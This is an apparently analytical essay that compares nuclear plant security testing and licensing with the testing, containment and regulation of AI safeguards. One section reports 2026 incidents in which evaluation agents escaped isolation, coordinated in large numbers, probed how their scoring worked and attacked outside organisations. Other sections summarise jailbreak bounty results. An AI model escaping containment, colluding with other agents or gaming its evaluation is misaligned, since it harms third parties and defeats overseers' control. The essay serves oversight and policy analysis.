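In 2025, the NRC completed 33 exercises in 18 inspections. It rated 30 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. It cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because Congress had not passed the agency's funding. From 2018 to 2025, it rated eight exercises as ineffective, never more than two in a year. The NRC classed the resulting findings as having very low security significance.

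Lyman puts the recent failure rate at about 5 to 10 percent of plants a year. In 2025, 6 percent of exercises were ineffective, which is close to that range, but none were in 2020 or 2024.

The fall from 47 percent is too large to be explained by the change from counting plants to counting exercises. The NRC also made the assumed attacker stronger in 2003, which should have made the exercises harder for the defenders to win. Even Lyman, a persistent critic of the agency, accepts that security at the plants improved significantly.

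### How exercises differ from real attacks

The guards know roughly when the exercise will take place, but a real attack could come on any night after many quiet years, when they may be tired or slow to believe an alarm. An operator can check alertness better with small, unannounced tests, such as sending someone through a search point with a dummy weapon.

The plant's exercise planners also see the attack scenario in advance. They need it to prepare the controllers, who supervise the exercise, and they can object to parts they consider unrealistic. If the details reach the guards, the result is worthless, as happened in a 2003 test at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

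For safety, neither side can fire live ammunition or blow up a wall, so controllers have to decide what would have happened, and they sometimes stop the action to do so. These pauses may give guards time to reach better positions or let attackers get past a barrier more easily than they would in reality.

The attackers also have ties to the industry they are testing. According to the NRC, the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute manages one of the two mock adversary forces for power plants, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. The companies whose guards are being tested have an interest in seeing the guards win. This does not mean that the attackers hold back, and NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise the attackers.

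### How little ten wins prove

Suppose a site would lose a fraction *f* of attacks like those in its exercises, and that each exercise is independent. The chance that it wins *n* exercises in a row is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

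| Wins in a row | Highest plausible failure rate | Years needed at two exercises every three years | Years needed at one exercise every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 26% | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 14% | 30 | 60 |
| 59 | 5% | 89 | 177 |

A site that has won ten exercises in a row could still lose about one attack in four. By the tenth exercise, it will probably have replaced many of its guards and much of its equipment, so the early wins may no longer be relevant. The site could also count its own annual exercises, but it can influence those more easily.

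Combining results from many plants gives a larger sample. Two failures in 33 exercises are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 18 percent for the plants as a group. However, an average can hide a few weak plants. If 45 plants each lost 2 percent of exercises and five lost 40 percent, the overall rate would be just under 6 percent, about the same as in 2025. Each weak plant would still have a 36 percent chance of winning two exercises in a row.

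The calculation assumes the exercises were a random sample of possible attacks, but the NRC aimed its scenarios at likely weak points. Defeating a well-chosen attack is better evidence of protection than defeating a typical one, though it is still little evidence of protection against attacks that nobody thought of.

A loss for the defenders is much more informative than a win because it reveals at least one attack that works against the site, so exercises are better for finding weaknesses than for certifying that a site is safe. Analysts can also improve the effectiveness calculation using what they learn, such as how long the guards took to reach their positions.

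### What changed after Executive Order 14300

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors. In July, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the agency to stop leading exercises at operating plants and let the plants lead them.

In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (NRC, 3 February 2026), NRC staff proposed a smaller change. The number of NRC-led exercises had dropped from two to one in January, with inspectors also observing one exercise run by the plant. The staff wanted to return to two NRC-led exercises, held during a single inspection. They argued that a single exercise might end quickly, test only one narrow line of attack and leave most of the guards with little to do.

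The commissioners rejected that part of the proposal in early April. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will lead one exercise per inspection and continue to observe another that the plant runs. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, it will only observe one plant-run exercise. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) also reports that the NRC-led exercises will end by 2028. The NRC (2026) issued its new inspection procedure for force-on-force exercises on 5 June.

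The commissioners did accept the staff's proposal to give plants a larger role in writing scenarios. If a plant chooses this option, the NRC selects the targets, the direction of the attack and the attackers' attributes, and the plant writes the detailed scenario for the NRC to approve. This saves inspectors' time. The NRC staff estimates that an inspection with one exercise would take 112 to 176 hours of direct work, compared with 393 under the previous procedure. However, when a plant writes its own test, its operators may leave out the attack they fear most, and the NRC will need enough expertise to notice the omission.

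The agency will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective". The staff said these labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that simulated weapons and pauses could distort the result. Plants may accept harder scenarios if losing does not count as a failure. But the annual report to Congress will no longer contain formal outcomes, so the public will lose the figures that let it compare 2025 with earlier years.

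The staff also plan to limit how strong the mock attackers can be. They would use a scoring method, developed by the industry and subject to NRC review, that limits how many attributes of the design basis threat one scenario can combine. For certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, they plan to replace performance tests with other kinds of assessment.

A limit could make scenarios more realistic. But if it is too low, the exercises will not test whether plants can defend against the full threat, which they would still have to do. GAO criticized the exercises for the same weakness in 2003.

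The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the revised security inspections keep their basic goals while using about half the resources. Lyman disagrees in a Union of Concerned Scientists statement, *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), where he compares the future exercises to a professional wrestling match and argues that the conflict of interest violates the NRC's mandate from Congress. The agency's lawyers did not object to the staff's proposal, but that proposal would have kept the NRC leading the exercises.

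The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines. With so few exercises, though, a decline could be hard to see. If the NRC watches 18 exercises a year and the failure rate doubles from 6 to 12 percent, the expected number of failures rises only from about one to about two. The agency would still see one failure or none in roughly one year in three.

The timing is also awkward because the NRC proposed security regulations in June that it said would replace prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework (*Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). That change would make an independent test of each operator's design more important, but the NRC will have less control over the test if it only observes the plant's own exercise.

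### Red teams and bug bounties for AI models

Red-teaming a developer's safeguards is the closest AI equivalent of a force-on-force exercise. In a bug bounty, the developer pays people who find and report weaknesses. In both, failure can be defined precisely, for example as a universal jailbreak that works on every question on a set list.

Anthropic published the results of one such test in February 2025. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get past prototype filters on one of its Claude models. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. None found one method that produced detailed answers to all ten questions.

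The prototype refused too many harmless questions, so Anthropic changed it and opened a new version to the public for a week. This time, 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on an eight-level challenge. Four passed every level, and one of the four found a universal jailbreak.

The second result is consistent with the first. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, a test of 3,000 hours without a success rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. One success in 3,700 hours is well below that rate. The filters and rules had also changed, so Anthropic could not assume that the earlier result applied to the new version.

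In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Time to first failure is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because it shows that the second model's safeguards were much stronger, even though both failed.

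OpenAI similarly offered a bounty in July 2025, promising $25,000 to the first accepted tester who found a universal jailbreak for ChatGPT agent that worked on ten biology and chemistry questions. Rewarding only the first success gives testers a reason to work quickly, but less reason to look for a second weakness once somebody has claimed the prize. If nobody claims it, outsiders need to know how many people tried and for how long.

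These tests mainly check whether filters block answers, so they are closer to component tests than to a force-on-force exercise. A full exercise would also test whether staff notice the attempt, close the account and keep the tester from coming back. Developers could run one by giving testers ordinary accounts and not telling the monitoring staff when the test will happen.

### Where AI testing is easier and harder

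AI developers can repeat tests far more easily than nuclear operators can. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge held more than 300,000 conversations with the model in a week, while the NRC completed 33 exercises in all of 2025. AI testers also attack the real software, so nobody has to decide whether a simulated shot would have hit.

Tests of protection against weight theft can be almost as realistic. A developer can put a dummy file the same size as the model's weights on its servers and ask a red team to steal it. If the team succeeds, the developer learns about the weakness without losing the model.

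But the conversations in a jailbreak test, like repeated attempts at misuse, are not independent, so the figure of one success per 1,000 hours is only a rough guide.

Testers also differ greatly in skill. Suppose that one person in 200 could defeat a filter and that a developer recruits 100 testers at random. There is about a 61 percent chance (0.995<sup>100</sup>) that none of them could defeat it, and giving the same people more hours would not help much. Among a million users, about 5,000 could defeat the filter. A developer should therefore report the number of testers and their experience, as well as the total hours.

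An AI model may change soon after a test, whereas a nuclear plant's walls and guard posts usually stay in place for years. A developer can release a new version within weeks, and a small change to a filter may fix one weakness and create another. Automated tests can repeat known attacks on each new version at low cost, but they won't necessarily find new attacks.

In both fields, it matters who employs the testers. A developer that recruits its own red team can choose the testers, the questions and what counts as success. A government institute can make those choices more independently, though it still needs adequate access to the system. In that respect, an evaluation by the UK institute is closer to an NRC-led exercise than to the plant-run exercises that will replace it.

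### A pass mark tied to a stated adversary

A developer that reports 3,000 hours of testing has described its effort, but not which adversary its safeguards can stop. A useful pass mark would specify the adversary, the time and tools it has, what counts as success, and how often the safeguards may fail.

The invented group in the sample threat description has four members, one with a biology degree, and keeps trying for six months. If each member spends ten hours a week on the project, the group has about 1,040 hours in total. A regulator could, for example, require a developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 5 percent of such groups would get a full set of useful answers.

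To meet that standard, the developer could recruit 59 similar teams, all of which would have to fail. Together they would spend about 61,000 hours, around 20 times the hours testers spent in Anthropic's first trial. A large developer could do this, though it would be expensive, but no nuclear plant could hold 59 full exercises under similar conditions.

Requiring every team to fail would also reject some good safeguards. If the safeguards stopped 98 percent of teams, there would still be about a 70 percent chance that at least one of the 59 would succeed. The regulator could allow one success, but the developer would then need 93 teams to support the same claim.

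A cheaper test would use a few experts in place of many novices. If experts with 1,040 hours cannot defeat the safeguards, the novice group is unlikely to do so. Safeguards that experts defeat in seven hours would fail this test, but they might still stop novices. The developer could measure the difference by timing both groups as they attack the same older model. If novices took 50 times as long as experts, seven expert hours would correspond to about 350 novice hours, well short of the 1,040 available to the group. This ratio might not hold for a newer model, so the developer would need a safety margin.

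Six months is also too long to wait if the model changes every few weeks. A regulator could require a short expert test before each release and a longer test with novice teams once a year, or after a major change to the safeguards. Because novices can use jailbreaks that experts publish, the developer would need to pass a separate test of how quickly it finds and blocks a published jailbreak.

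## Failures at sites and systems believed to be protected

A site can receive good ratings for years and still fail under ordinary conditions. Investigators then need to find out which part of the system was at fault, because each kind of fault needs a different repair.

| Where the fault lies | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Somebody underestimated the possible harm | Move the material or model to a higher tier |
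| Adversary description | The attackers had numbers, skills or access that nobody had planned for | Revise the description and the design |
| Listed measures | The rules or the design lacked a measure that the expected adversary called for | Add it |
| Upkeep | The measure existed, but it was broken or badly set up, or staff ignored it | Fix the equipment, the staffing or the training |
| Test | The test could not have revealed the problem, or the people tested knew its contents | Change the test or who controls it |

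One incident can involve several of these faults. In the best-documented nuclear case, most of them were in upkeep and testing.

### The intrusion at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE), whose nuclear security agency, NNSA, oversees the contractors that run and guard it. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure in the country.

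Early on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two army veterans, aged 57 and 63, cut through fences to reach the building that holds Y-12's highly enriched uranium. They painted antiwar slogans on it, splashed it with blood and struck a corner with small hammers. *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015), the Sixth Circuit's ruling on their appeal, describes four layers of fences on their route. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes three around the building itself.

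According to the Inspector General, guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, although the rules required a fixed one because an intruder can see where a movable camera is pointing. The camera showed the activists cutting through the barriers, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often arrived at night without notice.

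The officer who eventually drove to the scene stayed in the car to answer a supervisor's phone call. He noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived and secured the scene.

The sensors at Y-12 reacted to the intrusion, but people failed to respond properly. If sensors catch 95 percent of intruders but guards correctly assess only one real alarm in ten, the site detects 9.5 percent of intruders, and perfect sensors would raise that only to 10 percent.

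The guards at Y-12 had learned to distrust the alarms. ExchangeMonitor's *House lawmakers more accountability for Y-12 security breach needed* mentions reports of as many as 200 false alarms a day. At that rate, a guard who dismissed every alarm would almost always have been right.

### Broken cameras and temporary substitutes

A fixed camera covering the place where the activists broke in had been out of service for about six months. DOE required work on critical security equipment to begin within 24 hours, but Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical, although another weapons site, the Pantex Plant in Texas, did. The American Institute of Physics reported from a congressional hearing that one of two non-working cameras at Y-12 only had to be switched back on and the other took 24 hours to repair.

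When equipment broke, Y-12 used compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to check an area that a camera no longer covered. Federal officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that they could not press the contractor to make repairs as long as such measures were in place. One said that cost could make a temporary measure permanent. These measures made the site more dependent on its guards, but the security contractor, under pressure to cut spending, had ended nightly patrols inside the protected area and reduced the number of roving patrols.

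The contractor and federal officials both received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither worked out how the faults together would affect security. Guards starting a shift did not get this information, and often discovered that a camera was dead only when they tried to use it. A site can tolerate one dead camera if patrols are frequent and guards take alarms seriously, but Y-12 had weakened its cameras, patrols and response to alarms at the same time.

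A missing barrier is a more disputed cause. NNSA dropped plans for an additional delay barrier while the building was under construction. One official said the building's other security features made the barrier unnecessary, while others blamed the budget. The Inspector General thought the barrier would have complicated or delayed the intrusion and might have prevented it. But the guards were slow to respond to alarms, which limits how much extra delay could have helped.

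### What the earlier assessments had found

NNSA had considered Y-12 one of its most innovative and better-performing sites. The site's high ratings were based on the site office's quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. Two levels of government approval therefore depended on information from the companies under review.

In May 2012, two months before the intrusion, a DOE inspection office found that Y-12's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The Inspector General did not dispute this, but pointed out that the inspectors had examined only the alarm system. The finding was probably correct for the sensors, but it did not cover the guards.

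The site's own equipment tests were weaker still, because staff checked only that a device was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. One feature had stopped working, and nobody could say when. The Inspector General thought guards would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone if this feature had been working.

Reviewers outside the Inspector General's office reached similar conclusions. ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014) quotes an internal DOE review's finding that weak oversight "essentially blinded NNSA senior management" to the condition of the site's protection. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013), a hearing on the intrusion, the chairman listed reviews from 1999, 2002 and 2005 that had found the same basic problems. Donald Alston, a retired general who had helped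 conduct another review, testified that DOE had graded its own progress on about 111 recommendations from the 2005 study, and he disagreed with a number of those grades.

The main faults at Y-12 were in upkeep, including the guards' conduct, and in tests too narrow to reveal those problems. The tier was not at fault, because the uranium already received some of the strongest protection in the country. The adversary description was almost certainly not at fault either, since the site prepared for armed attackers and the three intruders had no guns.

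### Defenders who knew the attack plan

Y-12 had already had a problem with its security tests nine years earlier. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) examined an exercise on 26 June 2003 in which guards defended the site against four simulated attacks. A computer model had predicted that they would decisively lose two. When they won all four, the site manager became suspicious and ordered an inquiry.

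The day before the exercise, two of the defenders watched computer simulations of all four attacks. They denied that this had affected what they did. But when inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that a defender could tell from certain early events which attack was under way. The inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results of the exercise.

Current and former guards also described a pattern of cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told defenders which building and wall the attackers would choose, swapped in the best guards, and kept extra armed guards on standby. Some defenders had allegedly put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that detect simulated gunshots, so that hits would not register. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and two employees whom witnesses accused of passing on test information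 denied it. The evidence for the 2003 exercise is much stronger than that for the longer pattern.

The site manager could recognise a suspicious result because he had a prediction to compare it with. Without the computer model, four wins would have looked like proof of a strong guard force. An evaluator of AI safeguards could likewise record an expected result before a red-team test and investigate a surprising success as carefully as a failure.

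The problem recurred during the inspection that followed the 2012 intrusion. An inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard's patrol car. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012), the test and its answers had gone to numerous guards and their supervisors. Everyone involved denied intending to cheat, which the Inspector General found hard to believe. The inspectors had sent the test to the contractor for review because federal officials at such sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to check it. A regulator that needs the operator's expertise to check its tests may be unable to keep them secret from the operator.

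### The break-in at Pelindaba

Two armed groups broke into the Pelindaba nuclear research centre in South Africa on 8 November 2007. The Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba* reports that the site stores nearly a quarter of a ton of uranium suitable for a bomb. One group got past an anti-tampering device on an electrical box, turned off alarms and cut the power to part of the fence. They then walked more than a kilometre to the emergency control centre, where they shot a man, and fled after his colleague called for help. The other group exchanged fire with a security patrol and also left.

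Accounts of the attackers' purpose differ. The government called the raid a routine burglary. People familiar with an unpublished investigation told the Center it had concluded that the raiders had inside help and were probably after the uranium. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* gives some support to the claim of inside help, since the operator itself said the intruders already knew about the security measures. More than seven years after the raid, the Center reported that the authorities had charged nobody.

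Official reviews also reached different conclusions. Experts sent by the IAEA (2008) found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat and said that an upgrade plan begun in 2006 was an "appropriate basis" for protection. South Africa's own regulator told the Sowetan (*No threat to reactor*, 2008) that the evidence pointed to negligence by some security staff, and it ordered more protective measures.

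The listed measures were probably at fault, because attackers could disable several layers from one place. The regulator also found negligence, which indicates poor upkeep. If the raiders had inside help, the adversary description may also have understated the threat, but outsiders cannot check this. Nothing suggests that the tier was wrong, and the raiders never reached the uranium vault, so the raid did not test it.

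Luck did much to prevent a worse outcome at Pelindaba. According to the Center, the man in the control centre noticed the intruders because a colleague's dog barked. In an American exercise, inspectors might have rated such a result "indeterminate" because the dog was not part of the security plan.

### The open valve at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, somebody opened a valve by hand at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium and drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The turbine was badly damaged, and the reactor shut down. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that about 65,000 litres of oil escaped in 37 minutes and that repairs would cost an estimated 30 million euros.

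The culprit was probably an insider, though nobody has proved it. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reports that the operator's spokesman said no outsiders had entered the plant but would not say whether an employee could have done it. There were no security cameras near the valve, according to The Brussels Times' *The seven-year-long investigation into an attempted sabotage of the Doel* (2021). Electrabel, the operator, says in *Doel 4* that investigators never identified the person responsible.

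The valve let staff empty the oil quickly in a fire. Locking it would have made sabotage harder but could have made a fire more dangerous. A camera or a second person nearby would have avoided most of this conflict. The fault therefore lay mainly in the listed measures, and perhaps in an adversary description that gave too little weight to employees.

Whether the oil valve was in the right protection tier is harder to judge. The IAEA grades sabotage by how much radiation it could release, and World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* reports that the regulator saw no effect on the safety of workers or the public. By that standard, the valve, which was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, did not need the strongest protection. But the reactor stayed shut until 19 December, and Power Engineering put the possible loss at 40 million euros a month, or about 180 million euros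 in total. A state that also wants to protect its electricity supply has to count the harm from a shutdown separately.

### AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026

Protections failed at two AI developers in 2026 while they were testing their models' capabilities. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

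The evaluation depended on isolation that failed, and detection came too late to interrupt the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

The main faults were in the isolation measures and in whatever checks had led OpenAI to trust them. If OpenAI had planned for each agent to act alone, it also underestimated the adversary. Hundreds of agents that share discoveries can combine partial successes, as a group of thieves can, so testing whether one agent can escape would not be demanding enough.

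On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The evaluations were supposed to keep the models away from real targets, but incorrect settings left some within reach. The failure was mainly one of upkeep, like the Y-12 camera that only needed switching back on, and of testing, because nobody caught the error before the models did harm.

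Neither incident shows that the developers put their models in the wrong tier, but both show a difficulty with tiers. A developer has to choose the containment for an evaluation before the results show how capable the model is. It is safer to contain each test as if the model will reach the highest level the test can measure. Otherwise, a model that does unexpectedly well will be in an environment built for a weaker one.

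The harm from OpenAI's evaluation also fell on an outsider, Hugging Face, whereas the operator's mistakes at Y-12 harmed its own site. Hugging Face had no part in setting up the evaluation and no opportunity to inspect its barriers.

### Checking that a measure exists and testing that it works

An engineer can check that a test environment is isolated by reading its settings and confirming that they block outside connections. This is like checking that a camera has a feed, and it does not work if the settings do not do what the engineer expects. A program inside the environment can instead try to reach an outside address and confirm that the attempt fails. This test takes seconds, so a developer could require it before every run, and it would catch many simple misconfigurations.

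An automatic check would not catch a route that nobody had thought of. To find such routes, the developer needs skilled people or capable agents to spend time trying to get out, with a harmless target in place of a real company, and should let them work together. This test costs more than an automatic check, but it puts nobody outside the developer at risk.

Tests also have to include the people who respond to alarms. Suppose Y-12's guards properly investigated only one alarm in ten, and inspectors had sent a tester to the fence unannounced once a week. If the tests were independent, the guards would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing four in a row, so a month of cheap tests would almost certainly have exposed the problem. An AI developer could similarly insert simulated attacks into the records its monitoring staff review, and measure how many they find and how quickly.

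### How far so few cases can be generalised

These incidents are known because something went visibly wrong, so they cannot show how often approved protection fails. They also do not prove that favourable assessments are worthless. Suppose inspectors rate 90 sites as good and 10 as poor, and one good site and two poor ones later fail. A list of failures would include a highly rated site, although the poor sites failed at 18 times the rate of the good ones. To judge the ratings, researchers would also need records of the sites that did not fail, and much of that information is secret.

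The known failures may also be unrepresentative. The Y-12 activists wanted to be found, and the sabotage at Doel was bound to be noticed because the turbine could not run without oil. A patient insider who takes small amounts of material, or a spy who copies model weights, tries to leave no sign. Investigators have therefore seen more of the failures that are easy to detect, and a developer that protected itself only against those could still miss a covert theft.

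The Y-12 intrusion is also weak evidence about theft, because the activists stayed outside the uranium building and did not try to take anything. The site's inner defences might have stopped a thief. But this one intrusion is enough to disprove the narrower claim that the site's outer protection was working as its ratings implied.

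## Approving safeguards and acting when they fall short

Finding a weakness, such as the broken camera at Y-12, helps little unless someone can order a repair and stop the work if the repair isn't made. In the nuclear system, the competent authority has that power and approves an operator's protection before any material arrives. AI developers still approve most of their own safeguards, although in 2026 some governments gained powers to check them.

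### From a security plan to a licence

An operator that wants to store plutonium first writes a security plan. Under paragraphs 3.12 and 3.27 of the IAEA's 2011 recommendations, the competent authority examines the proposed measures in detail and approves the plan before the state grants a licence. The IAEA's 2018 guide adds that this should happen before nuclear material enters the facility. If the authority finds a deficiency, the state can withhold the licence until the operator corrects it, or grant the licence with a deadline for the correction.

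Following the plan then becomes a condition of the licence. An operator that quietly cancels the patrols promised in its plan breaches its licence, even if nobody has attacked the site. A significant change, such as a new storage building, needs a fresh examination. The state can modify, suspend or revoke the licence at any stage of the facility's life.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to receiving plutonium is training a model. From then on, a thief has something to steal, and the model could take harmful action. Approval just before public release would come too late to prevent either danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of developers and governments. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally,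 according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

The developer does not know at that stage how capable the model will become, whereas a nuclear operator knows what material it is about to receive. A licence could therefore set a capability ceiling. The developer could train with the approved safeguards until an evaluation showed that the model had reached the ceiling, and would then have to stop and submit a stronger plan. Like any capability threshold, the ceiling would need a safety margin.

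### Inspections and sanctions

Under paragraph 3.20 of the recommendations, the authority regularly inspects the operator to check that it still follows its plan. Some inspections are unannounced, because an operator can put everything in order for a visit it expects. Inspectors may come at night or while a reactor is shut down for maintenance, and they look at procedures and staffing as well as equipment. The authority decides how often to visit based on the site's material, the threat and the operator's record.

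Operators must also report certain events within time limits the state sets. The IAEA's examples include attempted intrusions, missing material and leaks of sensitive information. They also include departures from the security plan, such as storm damage to a fence, so the authority can learn of a weakness before anyone exploits it. Sanctions can include suspending or revoking the licence and penalising individuals.

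Occasional visits are less useful for checking what a developer does with its computers. In November 2026, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains each model that "advances the frontier". According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the company will not use the model during that time for research on making future models more capable. An inspector who came on one random day a year would have about a 4 percent chance (14/365) of arriving during a given waiting period. Someone with permanent access to computing job records could check every day.

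### What happens when protection is inadequate

Paragraph 3.30 of the recommendations says that an operator whose system cannot provide the required protection should immediately put compensatory measures in place. The operator should then plan and carry out corrective actions within an agreed period, and the competent authority should review and approve them. If a vault sensor fails, for example, the operator might post a guard at the door within minutes and replace the sensor within five days.

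The repair deadline matters because the temporary substitute is often weaker than the original safeguard. Suppose a sensor detects 90 percent of intruders and the guard who replaces it notices 60 percent. Until the sensor is repaired, an intruder is four times as likely to get past unnoticed. At Y-12, such substitutes had removed the pressure to make repairs.

Under the IAEA's 2018 guide, inspectors follow the repair until they are satisfied that protection is effective again, and the operator adds the repair to the security plan. Before returning to normal operation, the operator only has to notify the authority of some repairs but needs explicit approval for others.

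This procedure depends on an agreed level of protection, because the guard is an adequate substitute only if the site still meets that level. If a developer's framework requires it to "sufficiently" reduce a risk, neither the developer nor an outsider has a comparable standard for judging a temporary measure.

### Why the authority has to be independent

A minister responsible for electricity might hesitate to close a badly guarded power plant during a cold winter, and could accept a temporary guard month after month. The competent authority is meant to be independent to avoid this conflict, and the IAEA's guide extends that independence to its operations, funding and staff. An authority that depends on the electricity ministry for its budget could find it hard to overrule the minister.

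A developer's chief executive faces a similar conflict when deciding whether to delay a model. Most companies' frameworks do little to resolve it. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored zero on whether it had a dedicated executive risk officer, and that seven of twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. It was often unclear who could veto a decision. Anthropic was an exception on the first measure, scoring 75 percent. A risk officer can challenge the chief executive but still works for the company.

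The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body, could take on part of the authority's role. Amodei suggested that an agency such as CAISSI set the capability thresholds above which the government could block training or release. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, reports that CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. The firm expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected CAISSI's capacity and independence. The name alone gives some reason to ask, since it combines "advancing innovation" with setting safety standards, and nuclear regulation separates these functions.

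Finding independent experts may be harder than drafting an independent mandate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 writers, offers guidance on implementing California's frontier AI law. By the time it appeared in November 2026, one writer had joined Anthropic, another had joined a California state agency, and one of the report's advisers had joined OpenAI. Such moves can spread useful knowledge, but regulators may hesitate to confront a company that could be their next employer.

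### Who can check AI developers

The table shows the main arrangements as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Timing | What it asks of developers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | State authorities |
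| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Disclose safety measures and report incidents promptly | Attorney General |
| Illinois's Senate Bill 315 | Audits from 2028 | Undergo an annual compliance audit | Independent auditors |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the company's board |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's | The evaluators |

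The European Commission has the strongest powers of these bodies. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider does not need the Commission's approval before training or releasing a model, so the Commission is closer to a nuclear inspector than a licensing authority.

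California relies on what Ziosi's report calls "trust but verify". Developers design and publish their own risk management, and the state verifies their claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws while it is still unclear which rules would work best. It suits a new field, but it lets a developer publish a weak framework and comply with it, whereas a nuclear authority can reject a weak security plan.

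California's penalties may encourage vague promises. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A promise to "consider" a pause is harder to violate than a promise to pause. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. This is sensible legal advice, but the easiest way to follow it is to promise less. A nuclear operator cannot reduce its legal exposure this way, because the authority would not approve the plan.

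On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI law and supply technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam's *United States* notes that Illinois also requires annual independent audits. A compliance audit can establish whether a company took the measures it said it would, but may not establish whether those measures were sufficient.

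California may go further, though its recommendations are not yet law. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

Tam describes a mostly voluntary federal approach. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Congress has not passed them. Their chances may improve in January, when the new Democratic majorities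 take their seats.

The embedded evaluators are the most direct response to the problem of checking software from outside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should slow capability growth so that risk prevention could keep up. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision.

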